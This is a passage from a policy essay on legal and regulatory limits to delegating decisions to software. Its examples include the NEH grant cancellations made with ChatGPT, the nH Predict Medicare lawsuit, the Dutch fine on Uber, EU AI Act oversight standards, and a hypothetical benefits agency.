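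Under SCHUFA, the test is how much the output influences the result. That suits gradual delegation better than checking for a person's name on the form. But the judgment doesn't say how much influence "strongly" requires, and it concerned a score that one company sold to another. An agency that runs its own software would argue that its staff review the recommendation as part of one process. European data protection authorities already require such review to be more than a token gesture.

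In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of situations in which solely automated decisions are allowed. The new text would also make clear that a decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have made it.

### The cancelled humanities grants

The fullest recent ruling on handing government decisions to a chatbot came in May 2026, in a case about the National Endowment for the Humanities. Congress created the endowment in 1965 to fund scholarship and public history. By statute, its chair awards grants with the advice of a council of 26 private citizens. In practice, expert panels review each proposal first. An official who had worked there for about two decades could recall it terminating only a couple of grants.

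On 12 March 2025 Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh met the endowment's leaders. Both worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting office President Trump had set up that January. They were in their twenties and had no experience of government or grants. Trump had ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity and inclusion" (DEI), and the endowment's staff had already rated grants by how closely they related to DEI. Fox wanted to find more grants to cancel among those the staff had not flagged.

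Fox pasted short descriptions from a spreadsheet into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted an "inclusive" exhibit, an edition of surviving Roman laws, the repair of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and a documentary about Jewish women's slave labour during the Holocaust.

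Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chair, did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. He asked DOGE to spare projects with no DEI component, but added in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. Between 1 and 3 April, letters that DOGE staff drafted and sent ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. DOGE had added McDonald's typed signature to the letters.

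Scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and individual grant holders sued. The government first gave the court 27 documents as its complete record, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. McMahon ordered it to produce the rest, and it produced about 3,700 more. Before that disclosure, she had found that the plaintiffs had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE lacked authority, but they won it afterwards. This strongly supports the litigators' argument about documents, since even the acting chair had not known how the list was made.

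The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon answered that DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and adopted the answers, and that there was "no distinction to be drawn here between the Government and ChatGPT". She noted that the government could not name one grant that Fox had saved because he disagreed with the chatbot. She concluded that the classifications were "the Government's own for constitutional purposes" (quoted in Ascher 2026, *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*).

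McMahon ruled for the plaintiffs on three grounds, none of which bans letting a chatbot decide. Cancelling grants for the views they expressed violated the First Amendment's protection of speech. Choosing which grants to cancel by race, sex and similar characteristics violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. And DOGE had acted *ultra vires*, beyond its legal powers, because Congress had given it no authority over these grants.

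The holding that the outputs were the government's own meant that the government could not use ChatGPT as an excuse, but it did not make using the chatbot unlawful. If the endowment's lawful chair had asked ChatGPT which projects had failed to file their required reports, and had then cancelled those grants without checking, the objection to DOGE's authority and most of the constitutional case would disappear. The plaintiffs would have to argue that the cancellations were arbitrary or breached the endowment's statute. Claims under the Administrative Procedure Act would have tested most directly whether careless automation was lawful, but McMahon left them undecided, partly because recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear them in a dispute over grants.

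The evidence was also unusually good. As Ascher says, a written exchange that reveals a discriminatory motive is very rare in constitutional litigation. Courts uphold *ultra vires* claims only in extreme cases, where officials have clearly exceeded a limit set by Congress. The episode took three weeks, so it is a poor comparison for delegation that builds up over years.

McMahon ordered the government to rescind the termination letters but didn't require it to pay the money immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. Federal rules ordinarily give the government sixty days to appeal. The Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), dated 30 June, reports that the endowment had begun restoring grants and mentions no appeal. The ruling doesn't bind other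 judges because it came from a trial court.

### The benefits agency in court

Suppose an applicant sues the hypothetical benefits agency for refusing a claim after it is down to 20 caseworkers and 4.8 minutes per file. No statute mentions the agency's software. The table shows roughly how each legal claim the applicant might bring would fare in a country that recognises it.

| Legal limit | Her argument | Likely result |
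|---|---|---|
| Who holds the power | The software decides, and the law names an official | Weak while an authorised official signs every case |
| Human mental process | A hurried signature is not a conclusion | Weak, since a brief mental process is still one |
| Fettering | Caseworkers never depart from the recommendation | Strong if the records show this |
| Reasons and arbitrariness | Nobody can explain her refusal | Strong if the reasons are missing or make no sense |
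| Due process | She had no fair chance to correct a mistake | Better for people who lose a benefit they already receive |
| Rules without comment | The software's settings work as an unpublished rule | Depends on the statute and its exemptions |
| Article 22 | Staff draw strongly on an automated recommendation | Fairly strong, unless national law authorises the system |

The due process claim may fail because the Supreme Court has never held that people who are only applying for a benefit have a property interest in it, although lower courts often accept that they do. Under Mathews, courts also weigh the agency's savings. Suppose the new arrangement wrongly refuses 4,000 more applications a year than the old one, or 1% of the total. Restoring the 180 lost posts would take 288,000 hours of work a year, or 72 hours for each mistake avoided. A judge could well find that too expensive and order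 a clearer notice and a proper appeal instead.

Fettering and the duty to give reasons are her best claims, and they address a real part of the harm. If she wins, an official has to look at her file again with an open mind and explain the result. A judge may also disapprove of the 4.8 minutes. But these doctrines apply to decisions about a person, and the cuts from 200 caseworkers to 20 were budget decisions. No doctrine in the table requires the agency to keep people who could do the work without the software. An agency could give every applicant lawful reasons and still lose its skills and its ability to reverse course. Whether anyone could challenge the series of cuts as a whole is a separate question that depends on who may sue and what they can prove.

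### What legislatures can authorise

Most of these limits come from a judge's reading of what the legislature intended, so the legislature can remove them by stating a different intention. Australia's social security legislation lets the head of the department arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and it treats a program's output as the department head's own decision. Where that provision applies, the *Pintarich* problem does not arise. Britain's Social Security Act 1998 similarly allows a computer to make benefit decisions if an official is responsible for its operation. In either country, the invented agency might not need its 20 signatures.

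Authorisation to automate a decision doesn't make the decision lawful if the software applies the law incorrectly. Huggins (2025), in *Regulating Automated Government Decision-Making*, describes an Australian system that cancelled the income support of 964 jobseekers. From 2022 the statute had required someone to exercise discretion before cancelling, but the department had not updated its processes and software. The Commonwealth Ombudsman found the cancellations unlawful. The Robodebt scheme raised hundreds of thousands of false debts against Australian welfare recipients. Huggins agrees with the legal scholar Yee-Fui Ng that the courts' reasoning about Robodebt would not prevent a department from automating welfare decisions with an accurate method.

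The royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automation in government services. The Australian government agreed in principle and opened a consultation in late 2024, but according to Huggins, Australia still had no dedicated framework as of November 2025.

Britain kept the EU's Article 22 after Brexit, but the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces it. Organisations may now generally make significant decisions by automated means if they tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions still apply to sensitive information such as health data, which many benefit claims involve. A decision counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that phrase covers.

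The Act changes data protection law. It doesn't repeal the rules on fettering or give any agency a new power to decide, so a British applicant could still bring some of the claims in the table. But she has lost the general presumption against solely automated decisions and has to rely on the safeguards that apply after a decision is made.

The effect of such a statute on the litigators' case depends on the country. American courts can strike down a statute that violates due process or the First Amendment, but British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. Australia has few constitutional rights of this kind, and Huggins calls its protections for people harmed by automated decisions comparatively weak. Litigators can still argue that the old doctrines make a government ask its legislature for permission, which at least puts the delegation on the public record. But the permission may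 be a single clause in a long bill, and few people outside the department may notice it.

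## The case for regulators that already have powers

People who favour sectoral regulators argue first that regulators can inspect a company's software before anyone sues, while a judge can't. A bank examiner, for example, can ask to see a lender's credit model before the lender has used it to reject anyone. These agencies already employ inspectors, can demand documents and have a statutory duty to protect patients, borrowers or depositors, even when few voters are interested.

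Supporters add that much of the relevant law already applies to software. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said in April 2023 that "there is no AI exemption to the laws on the books". Britain's government took a similar view that year, when it chose to rely on existing regulators instead of creating a new one for AI.

### Supervision, rulemaking and enforcement

Supervision is continuous contact between a regulator and the firms it oversees. At the largest US banks, examiners work year-round, reading internal reports and questioning staff. They usually keep their findings confidential. If they think a bank relies too heavily on a model, they can press its managers to fix the problem before any borrower complains. Banks have good reason to listen because a poor rating from examiners can restrict their growth.

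An agency uses rulemaking to set a binding requirement for every firm in its field. In the United States, this often takes more than a year because of public notice and comment. In enforcement, an agency investigates a suspected violation and can then order the firm to change its conduct or pay a fine.

Supervision looks best suited to gradual delegation, because an examiner who returns every year can compare this year's staffing with last year's.

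### Model guidance for US banks

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued SR 11-7, guidance on the risks of relying on models. Banks were to keep a list of their models, have people independent of the developers test them, and review each one at least once a year. To limit their dependence on suppliers, banks that bought models were to keep as much knowledge in-house as possible and have a plan in case a supplier stopped supporting a model.

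On 17 April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which mainly concerns banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

Suppose such a bank lets a statistical model approve most of its small-business loans. Under the revised principles, it should first work out how much lending depends on the model and what the model is for, because more important models warrant stricter checks. It should normally test the design and data before first use, although an urgent business need can justify starting earlier. Once the model is in use, the bank should compare predicted defaults with actual ones. It should understand how the model works even if a supplier built it and the bank can't see the code.

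The bank also needs "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective experts with enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed. This limits delegation a little, because the bank must keep or hire such experts. But a small team of statisticians would be enough, so the bank need not keep loan officers who could judge a bakery's creditworthiness from its accounts. The guidance also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a loss of human skill counts only if it might cost money.

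Banks do not have to follow any of this guidance. The agencies wrote that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", though examiners can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. SR 11-7 was never binding law either, and a 2021 regulation had already barred examiners from criticising a bank just for departing from guidance. Still, a bank can now cite the new sentence when an examiner asks for more.

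The revised guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to govern them through their general risk management. In its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC says the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems. For now, banks have less specific guidance for an AI agent that reads loan files and recommends outcomes than for a traditional credit score.

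The agencies say the revision better matches effort to risk after fifteen years of experience. That is reasonable for a bank with hundreds of minor models, but it is less clear why they dropped the 2011 advice on keeping knowledge in-house without replacing it. Separate guidance from 2023 on outside suppliers does cover contingency plans, and it isn't among the documents the OCC rescinded in April.

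### Medicare Advantage and the nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare is the US public health insurance programme, mainly for people over 65. About half of its members are covered by private plans called Medicare Advantage. Under a 2023 rule from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the programme, these plans must base decisions about whether care is medically necessary on the individual patient's circumstances, including their medical history, the doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. Before a plan refuses care on medical grounds, a physician or other professional with relevant expertise must review the case.

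The rule took effect in January 2024. The next month CMS explained that a plan may use software to predict how long a patient will need care, but may not end care because of that prediction alone. In 2025 the agency declined to adopt a further proposal specific to AI, but kept the requirements about individual patients.

The CMS rule is stricter than a signature requirement because it governs the basis for a decision. A health plan breaks the rule if it ends care solely because of the software's predicted discharge date, even if a doctor has nominally reviewed the case by copying that date onto a form.

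The best-known dispute over such software began before the rule took effect. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care, until he died.

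Lokken's estate and other patients sued the company in November 2023. They allege that it used a program called nH Predict in place of physicians. The program estimates how much care a patient needs by comparing them with similar patients in a database of about six million. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered, internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length. If managers applied that to each patient, a clinician could change a predicted 20-day stay by less than five hours.

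UnitedHealthcare replies that its medical directors make coverage decisions and that the tool helps staff and families plan care, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* (2025).

Patients normally have to complete four levels of appeal before they can go to court, and none of the plaintiffs had. Judge John Tunheim excused them from this requirement in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The plaintiffs alleged that the company issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process, so that nobody could complete it. At that stage of the case, he had to assume the allegations were true.

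The judge then dismissed five of the seven claims because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on these plans. The two contract claims survived because the company's insurance documents had promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A court can check whether the company kept that promise without applying state rules to Medicare.

The lawsuit is therefore about a broken promise and probably won't resolve whether the company violated the CMS rule. An insurer could avoid a similar claim by leaving the promise out of next year's documents. This helps the case for regulators, because a patient who can't sue under state law depends more on CMS to enforce its rule.

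In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over many of the records an inspector would want. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) covers documents on whether nH Predict's designers meant it to replace physicians, how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool, how the company evaluated the staff who coordinate care, and what savings it expected. UnitedHealth may withhold the source code and data. The order also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using the tool in 2019. CMS can audit these plans and could have asked for such records years earlier.

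The case is still far from a verdict. In the summer of 2026 the company asked to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits that would effectively change a price filed with a regulator. The patients objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier (Estate of Gene B. Lokken et al., *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). On 1 September the court allowed the change and moved the patients' deadline for naming experts to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The judge had not yet decided whether the patients can sue on behalf of everyone in their position.

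Regulators can also examine decisions that nobody challenged. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023. Patients appealed about 12% of those refusals and won more than 80% of the appeals. Nobody contested the other 2.8 million or so. Strong cases are probably more likely to reach an appeal, so the error rate among the uncontested refusals may be much lower. An auditor could estimate that rate by reviewing a random sample of the files.

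### Specific reasons for refusing credit

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a US lender that turns someone down must give the main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons must be specific and describe factors the lender actually used. Under Regulation B, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

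A lender that uses a scoring model therefore has to work out its reasons for a refusal from the score. One accepted method compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 40 points for her card balances where they averaged 75, 20 for time in her job where they averaged 32, and 90 for payment history where they averaged 88. The lender should name her balances first and her short time in the job second.

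Identifying the reasons for a credit denial is simple when each factor adds a fixed number of points to the applicant's score. In many machine-learning models the factors interact, so the effect of a high balance may depend on income, and two reasonable methods of identifying the reasons can produce different lists. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, stated in 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving the real reasons, and that a lender that cannot identify them should not use the model.

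The duty restricts which software a lender can buy, even before the lender refuses anyone. But it doesn't require any human involvement. A lender could dismiss every loan officer, refuse applicants automatically and send each of them an accurate explanation that the same system wrote.

The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025. This did not end the duty to give reasons, because that duty comes from a statute and a binding regulation. Applicants can also sue over violations themselves, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the bureau.

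### The Uber fine

Data-protection authorities enforce the EU's restriction on solely automated decisions. Their largest penalty for such decisions so far is the €824,990,000 fine that the Dutch authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. The case began with a complaint from 171 Uber drivers in France, which a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, brought to the French authority in 2020. The Dutch authority took the case because Uber's European headquarters are in the Netherlands.

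According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the case covers events from 2018 to 2022. Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers flagged for possible fraud or with customer ratings that were too low, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Blocked drivers could not earn money through the app. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the process. The French authority CNIL's account, *Automated decisions* (2026), refers to a "complete absence of human intervention".

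Uber disputes part of this, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. The authority based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, so the fine is large even if few people lost their accounts.

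Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling. Three earlier Dutch fines on the company also remain unresolved (Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

The dates weaken the argument that regulators act before people suffer harm. Uber says it ended the fraud suspensions in 2021 and the ratings-based deactivations in 2022, according to Nairametrics' *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions* (2026). The fine came about six years after the complaint and four years after the last of these practices stopped.

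The Dutch case could still influence other companies. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise businesses that routine approval of a system's recommendation is unlikely to count as human review. They recommend checking that the reviewer has the information and authority to depart from the recommendation. That advice goes further than the case, in which the Dutch authority found no reviewer at all. The invented benefits agency would be harder to fine because its 20 caseworkers sign every file.

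### Dependence on a system and on its supplier

All four powers can improve individual decisions, but they do much less to preserve an organisation's ability to work without the software.

| Power | Status in autumn 2026 | Single bad decisions | Dependence and loss of manual fallback | Many firms using one supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model guidance for US banks | Revised in April 2026; not binding | Indirectly, by improving the model | Slightly, through experts who can challenge it | No; shared weaknesses count only within one bank |
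| Medicare Advantage rule | In effect since January 2024 | Yes | Partly, since plans need clinicians to review refusals | No |
| Reasons for refusing credit | Binding statute and regulation | Yes | No | No |
| EU limits on solely automated decisions | In force; proposed rewording pending | Yes | Partly, since someone must be able to intervene | No |

The last column matters because checks inside one firm can miss a problem that many firms share. If ten banks buy the same credit model, each may test it properly and find a small weakness that it considers acceptable. An applicant whom the model misjudges is then refused by all ten. The nH Predict dispute also involves more than one firm. The UnitedHealth subsidiary behind the tool, naviHealth, also served Humana, another large Medicare insurer, which now faces a similar lawsuit.

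Financial supervisors have begun to address the risks of many firms relying on the same AI models and suppliers. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that common weaknesses in widely used AI models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks. In October 2025 the Financial Stability Board, which brings together authorities from major economies, published a report on monitoring AI in finance that treated reliance on a few suppliers as a central concern.

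The EU already has binding rules on suppliers under its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025. A bank or insurer that uses an outside technology service for an important function must have an exit plan for moving the work to another supplier or bringing it back in-house. In November 2025 European supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical to the financial sector, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The supervisors can inspect these companies directly.

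These rules come closer to addressing the harm from gradual delegation than anything in the table, but their purpose is to keep services running. A bank could meet the requirement by arranging to switch to a second company's model, even if it had nobody left who could assess a loan without a model.

### Sector borders, Loper Bright and weak guidance

A regulator can act only within its sector. Of the regulators described here, only a data-protection authority could act against the benefits agency. The same supplier might sell its software to a lender, a health insurer and a city council, and no single regulator would see all three. Supporters reply that most decisions with serious consequences fall within some regulator's authority, and that data-protection law crosses sectors.

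Divided responsibility is also a problem under a law that covers every sector. The EU's AI Act splits enforcement between national authorities and a central AI Office. In their analysis of the Act, *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue that occasional checks are a poor way to oversee agents that act continuously, and that governments struggle to pay for the expertise they need. An existing regulator has staff who know the industry, but it may lack people who understand the software.

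US agencies also have less freedom than they once did to interpret their own statutes. Under a 1984 precedent known as *Chevron*, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means, although they may still give weight to an agency's expertise. If CMS read the Medicare Act as requiring a minimum time for each review, it would have to persuade a judge that this was the best reading of the Act, not just a reasonable one.

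The ruling affects the four powers differently. Congress wrote the duty to give reasons for refusing credit into law, so that duty barely depends on deference. Congress can also still give an agency express discretion over a subject. The ruling does not apply to the European powers.

A 2026 case shows how insurers can challenge CMS without relying on *Loper Bright*. The agency gives Medicare Advantage plans star ratings, which affect their bonus payments. In May, a federal judge in Georgia ruled in favour of the insurer Clover, according to National Law Review's *Clover Health Decision Raises Significant Questions for CMS Star Ratings Framework*. The judge found that ten of the measures behind Clover's rating used data that the statute did not permit, and that CMS had adopted ten others without the required public comment. The ruling applies only to Clover, but *UnitedHealth Joins Wave Of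 Medicare Advantage Rating Suits* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports that UnitedHealth joined the insurers seeking to overturn their own ratings in November. Star ratings have little to do with nH Predict, but an insurer could use the same arguments against a new rule on coverage software.

An agency can avoid some of these lawsuits by issuing guidance, which is quicker to write. But firms may ignore guidance, and a later administration can easily withdraw it. Supporters answer that supervisors have informal influence beyond what is written down. An examiner could, for example, ask a bank to process a week of loan applications without its model, much as banks already rehearse recovery from a computer failure. None of the four powers requires such an exercise, though a supervisor with general authority over unsafe practices could probably request one. Bank supervision is confidential, so outsiders couldn't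 know whether any examiner had asked.

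## The case for technical standards

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to design certain AI systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". The Act doesn't specify how many files one person can properly review in a day, or how a supplier should check whether reviewers notice the software's mistakes. Supporters of technical standards argue that somebody has to settle these details, and that specialists can do it in advance.

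A technical standard sets out requirements or methods agreed by a committee, such as the dimensions of a plug or the steps for testing a program. *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (CEN-CENELEC, 2026), from two of the bodies that write European standards, argues that standards give companies legal certainty and turn regulation into practices engineers can use. Some companies hold a similar view. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations that develop AI applications, calls harmonised standards the "cornerstone" of efficient compliance with the Act.

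Standards can also cross borders more easily than laws. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Governance Needs ISO-like Interoperability Protocols, Not Just Laws*, point out that one country may class a system as low-risk and another as high-risk, so its maker has to repeat the assessment. They want laws to define acceptable behaviour and standards to specify how a company demonstrates it. Rival governments sometimes share a standard. In November 2026, Chinese officials announced that the EU had adopted an international standard on AI data quality whose development China had led, according to 24 Chasa's *EU adopts Chinese standard on data quality in artificial intelligence*.

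The third argument is that a designer can follow a standard early, while still sketching the reviewer's screen. If the standard calls for a button that reverses the software's decision, every agency that buys the product gets the button.

Wasi and colleagues warn that large companies can capture standards and use them to keep smaller rivals out, so it matters who sits on the standards committees. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records an official request for more openness.

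### How a voluntary document gains force

Nobody has to follow a standard just because a committee has published it. The EU gives some standards legal weight through a procedure with five main steps:

1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard. For the AI Act it did so in May 2023.
2. A committee drafts the text. For AI this is Joint Technical Committee 21, which CEN and CENELEC run together.
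3. National standards bodies collect comments and vote on the draft, a stage known as the enquiry. A second, formal vote normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains.
5. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The document is then a harmonised standard, and a supplier that follows it enjoys a presumption that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

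A supplier may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its method satisfies the Act, so most would rather follow the standard. An authority can rebut the presumption of compliance by showing that a particular system breaks the law despite following the standard.

Regulators can also adopt a standard more informally. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), pointed companies to a draft European standard in its guide to human oversight, long before the standard was final. The US Food and Drug Administration keeps a list of standards it recognises, and a company that declares its medical device meets one can submit less test data.

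A contract can make a standard binding on whoever signs it. Wasi and colleagues cite the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components, which US government purchasing rules made nearly mandatory without a treaty. An insurer could similarly refuse to cover a hospital's diagnostic software unless the software's supplier holds a certificate.

Finally, a standard can serve as evidence in court. Someone who sues for negligence has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and a published standard suggests what careful people in that field do. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a court can require more than common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although carrying them was not yet general practice. Legislatures can give a standard more weight. Under a Texas law in force since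 January 2026, a company can have a defence if its internal review uncovers a violation and it substantially follows a recognised framework for managing AI risk.

### Late standards and the EU's delay

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices, and systems for uses the Act lists, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who qualifies for public benefits. The duties for listed uses were due to apply in August 2026.

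The standards were not ready in time. A presentation in the Council of the EU's documents shows that the Commission first gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025, then moved the deadline to August 2026. It projected delivery in the second half of 2026, so companies would have received the details around the time they had to comply with them, or later.

The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards or other support tools, according to an Austrian Parliament summary. Lawmakers chose fixed dates instead. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026. The regulation delayed the duties for listed uses by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028.

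Late standards were an official reason for the delay but not the only one. The recitals of the Council of the EU (2026) text also cite the slow creation of national authorities, and National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* adds that the Commission's guidance on classifying systems was late. The recitals don't rank these causes. Still, the Commission's first proposal would have given nominally voluntary standards considerable power, because unfinished committee work could have delayed duties that elected lawmakers had already passed.

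The benefits agency's software is not built into a regulated product, so its supplier has until December 2027, the earlier of the two possible dates, to comply. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must eventually comply even if their design does not change, and the original Act gave them until August 2030. The agency might have finished its cuts by then.

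EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete the whole procedure. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and the Commission's citation took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that following the standard creates a presumption of compliance with Article 17. That article requires suppliers to keep a system of procedures for design, testing, record-keeping and similar tasks, but does not cover human oversight.

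Other standards are further behind. The drafts in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), which covers logging, entered the enquiry stage in May 2026. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists 18 published documents from the committee and 35 in preparation, though many are not meant for citation under the Act.

To save time, the standards bodies decided that some drafts could skip the formal vote if the enquiry went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Enquiry comments on a draft that skipped the vote would have to wait for the next version, so a standard could be published with a gap that a trade union had already pointed out. The Commission has since proposed broader changes to cut the average time for developing a standard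 from six years to four. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the changes would also clarify when "common specifications" can be used in place of a standard that isn't ready.

### Article 14 and the draft oversight standard

Under Article 14, the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to:

- understand its capacities and limits well enough to monitor it
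- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or "disregard, override or reverse the output"
- stop the system safely

These abilities must be proportionate to the circumstances. The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider builds oversight measures into the product or specifies measures for the deployer to take. Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and give them support. The German engineering association VDE notes that the deployer must also follow the instructions for use and suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

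These duties still apply when an agency has a person sign off on the system's decisions. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk. By contrast, an organisation can avoid the GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions by involving a person meaningfully.

A committee is now drafting the standard meant to fill in the details of Article 14. The German standards institute, DIN, published the English text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) in August and took comments until 7 October. The draft divides oversight measures into retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. It has separate clauses on how quickly a person must react, on overload, and on testing for automation bias. The clause on testing seems to go further than Article 14, which only requires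 that overseers be able to remain aware of the bias.

The clause on overload comes closest to addressing the problem of 20 caseworkers with 400,000 files. But according to the DIN project description, the standard is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market or into service, while the agency using the system makes the staff cuts. A provider could partly address this through its instructions. If they called for at least 15 minutes per file, the agency would have to follow them under Article 26 and would need about 63 caseworkers. However, the provider sells its software partly on the promise of lower staff costs, so it has little reason to set a high minimum.

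### ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies, published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It applies to organisations that use AI as well as those that make it. The standard requires an organisation to set up and keep improving a management system for AI, with a policy, assigned responsibilities, assessments of risk and of effects on people, internal audits, and a way to correct problems. An annex lists controls, including ones on responsible use. The organisation decides which it needs and records its reasons for leaving others out. An outside auditor can then certify the management system.

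The benefits agency could probably obtain such a certificate with 20 caseworkers. It would have to assess how hurried reviews affect applicants, make someone responsible for the issue and record what it did in response. An auditor might find the assessment unconvincing, but the standard sets no minimum review time or staffing level. ISO and IEC are also preparing a document specifically on human oversight, DIN's *Information technology* (2025), but it offers only guidance.

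The main reference in the United States is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It divides risk management into four functions called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. One stated goal is that "processes for human oversight are defined, assessed, and documented", and another is that an organisation can switch off a system that departs from its intended use. Saparning (2026) objects in *AI Deployment Authorisation* that the framework contains no thresholds, so an organisation can follow all of it and still not know whether its system is safe enough for a hospital.

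In early 2026, NIST asked for comments on how to secure AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and launched an initiative on agent standards. Related work deals with how an agent proves its identity and what its owner has authorised it to do. Good records of permissions would show an auditor which tasks an organisation has handed over to agents and when, but not whether its staff could take those tasks back.

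### Procedures and results

Most of these documents contain process standards, which require an organisation to follow a procedure, such as training its reviewers each year. An outcome standard requires a result, such as reviewers catching at least 80% of the errors in a test. Process standards suit many kinds of organisation and are fairly easy to audit. Their weakness is that even a careful training record doesn't show that reviewers learned to spot errors.

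*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes an outcome standard for the software itself. A public authority sets the highest failure rate it will accept, written δ, and the range of inputs over which that limit applies. A tester, who doesn't need to see the code, then estimates the system's failure rate from samples and adds a margin for sampling error. The system passes only if the total is no higher than δ.

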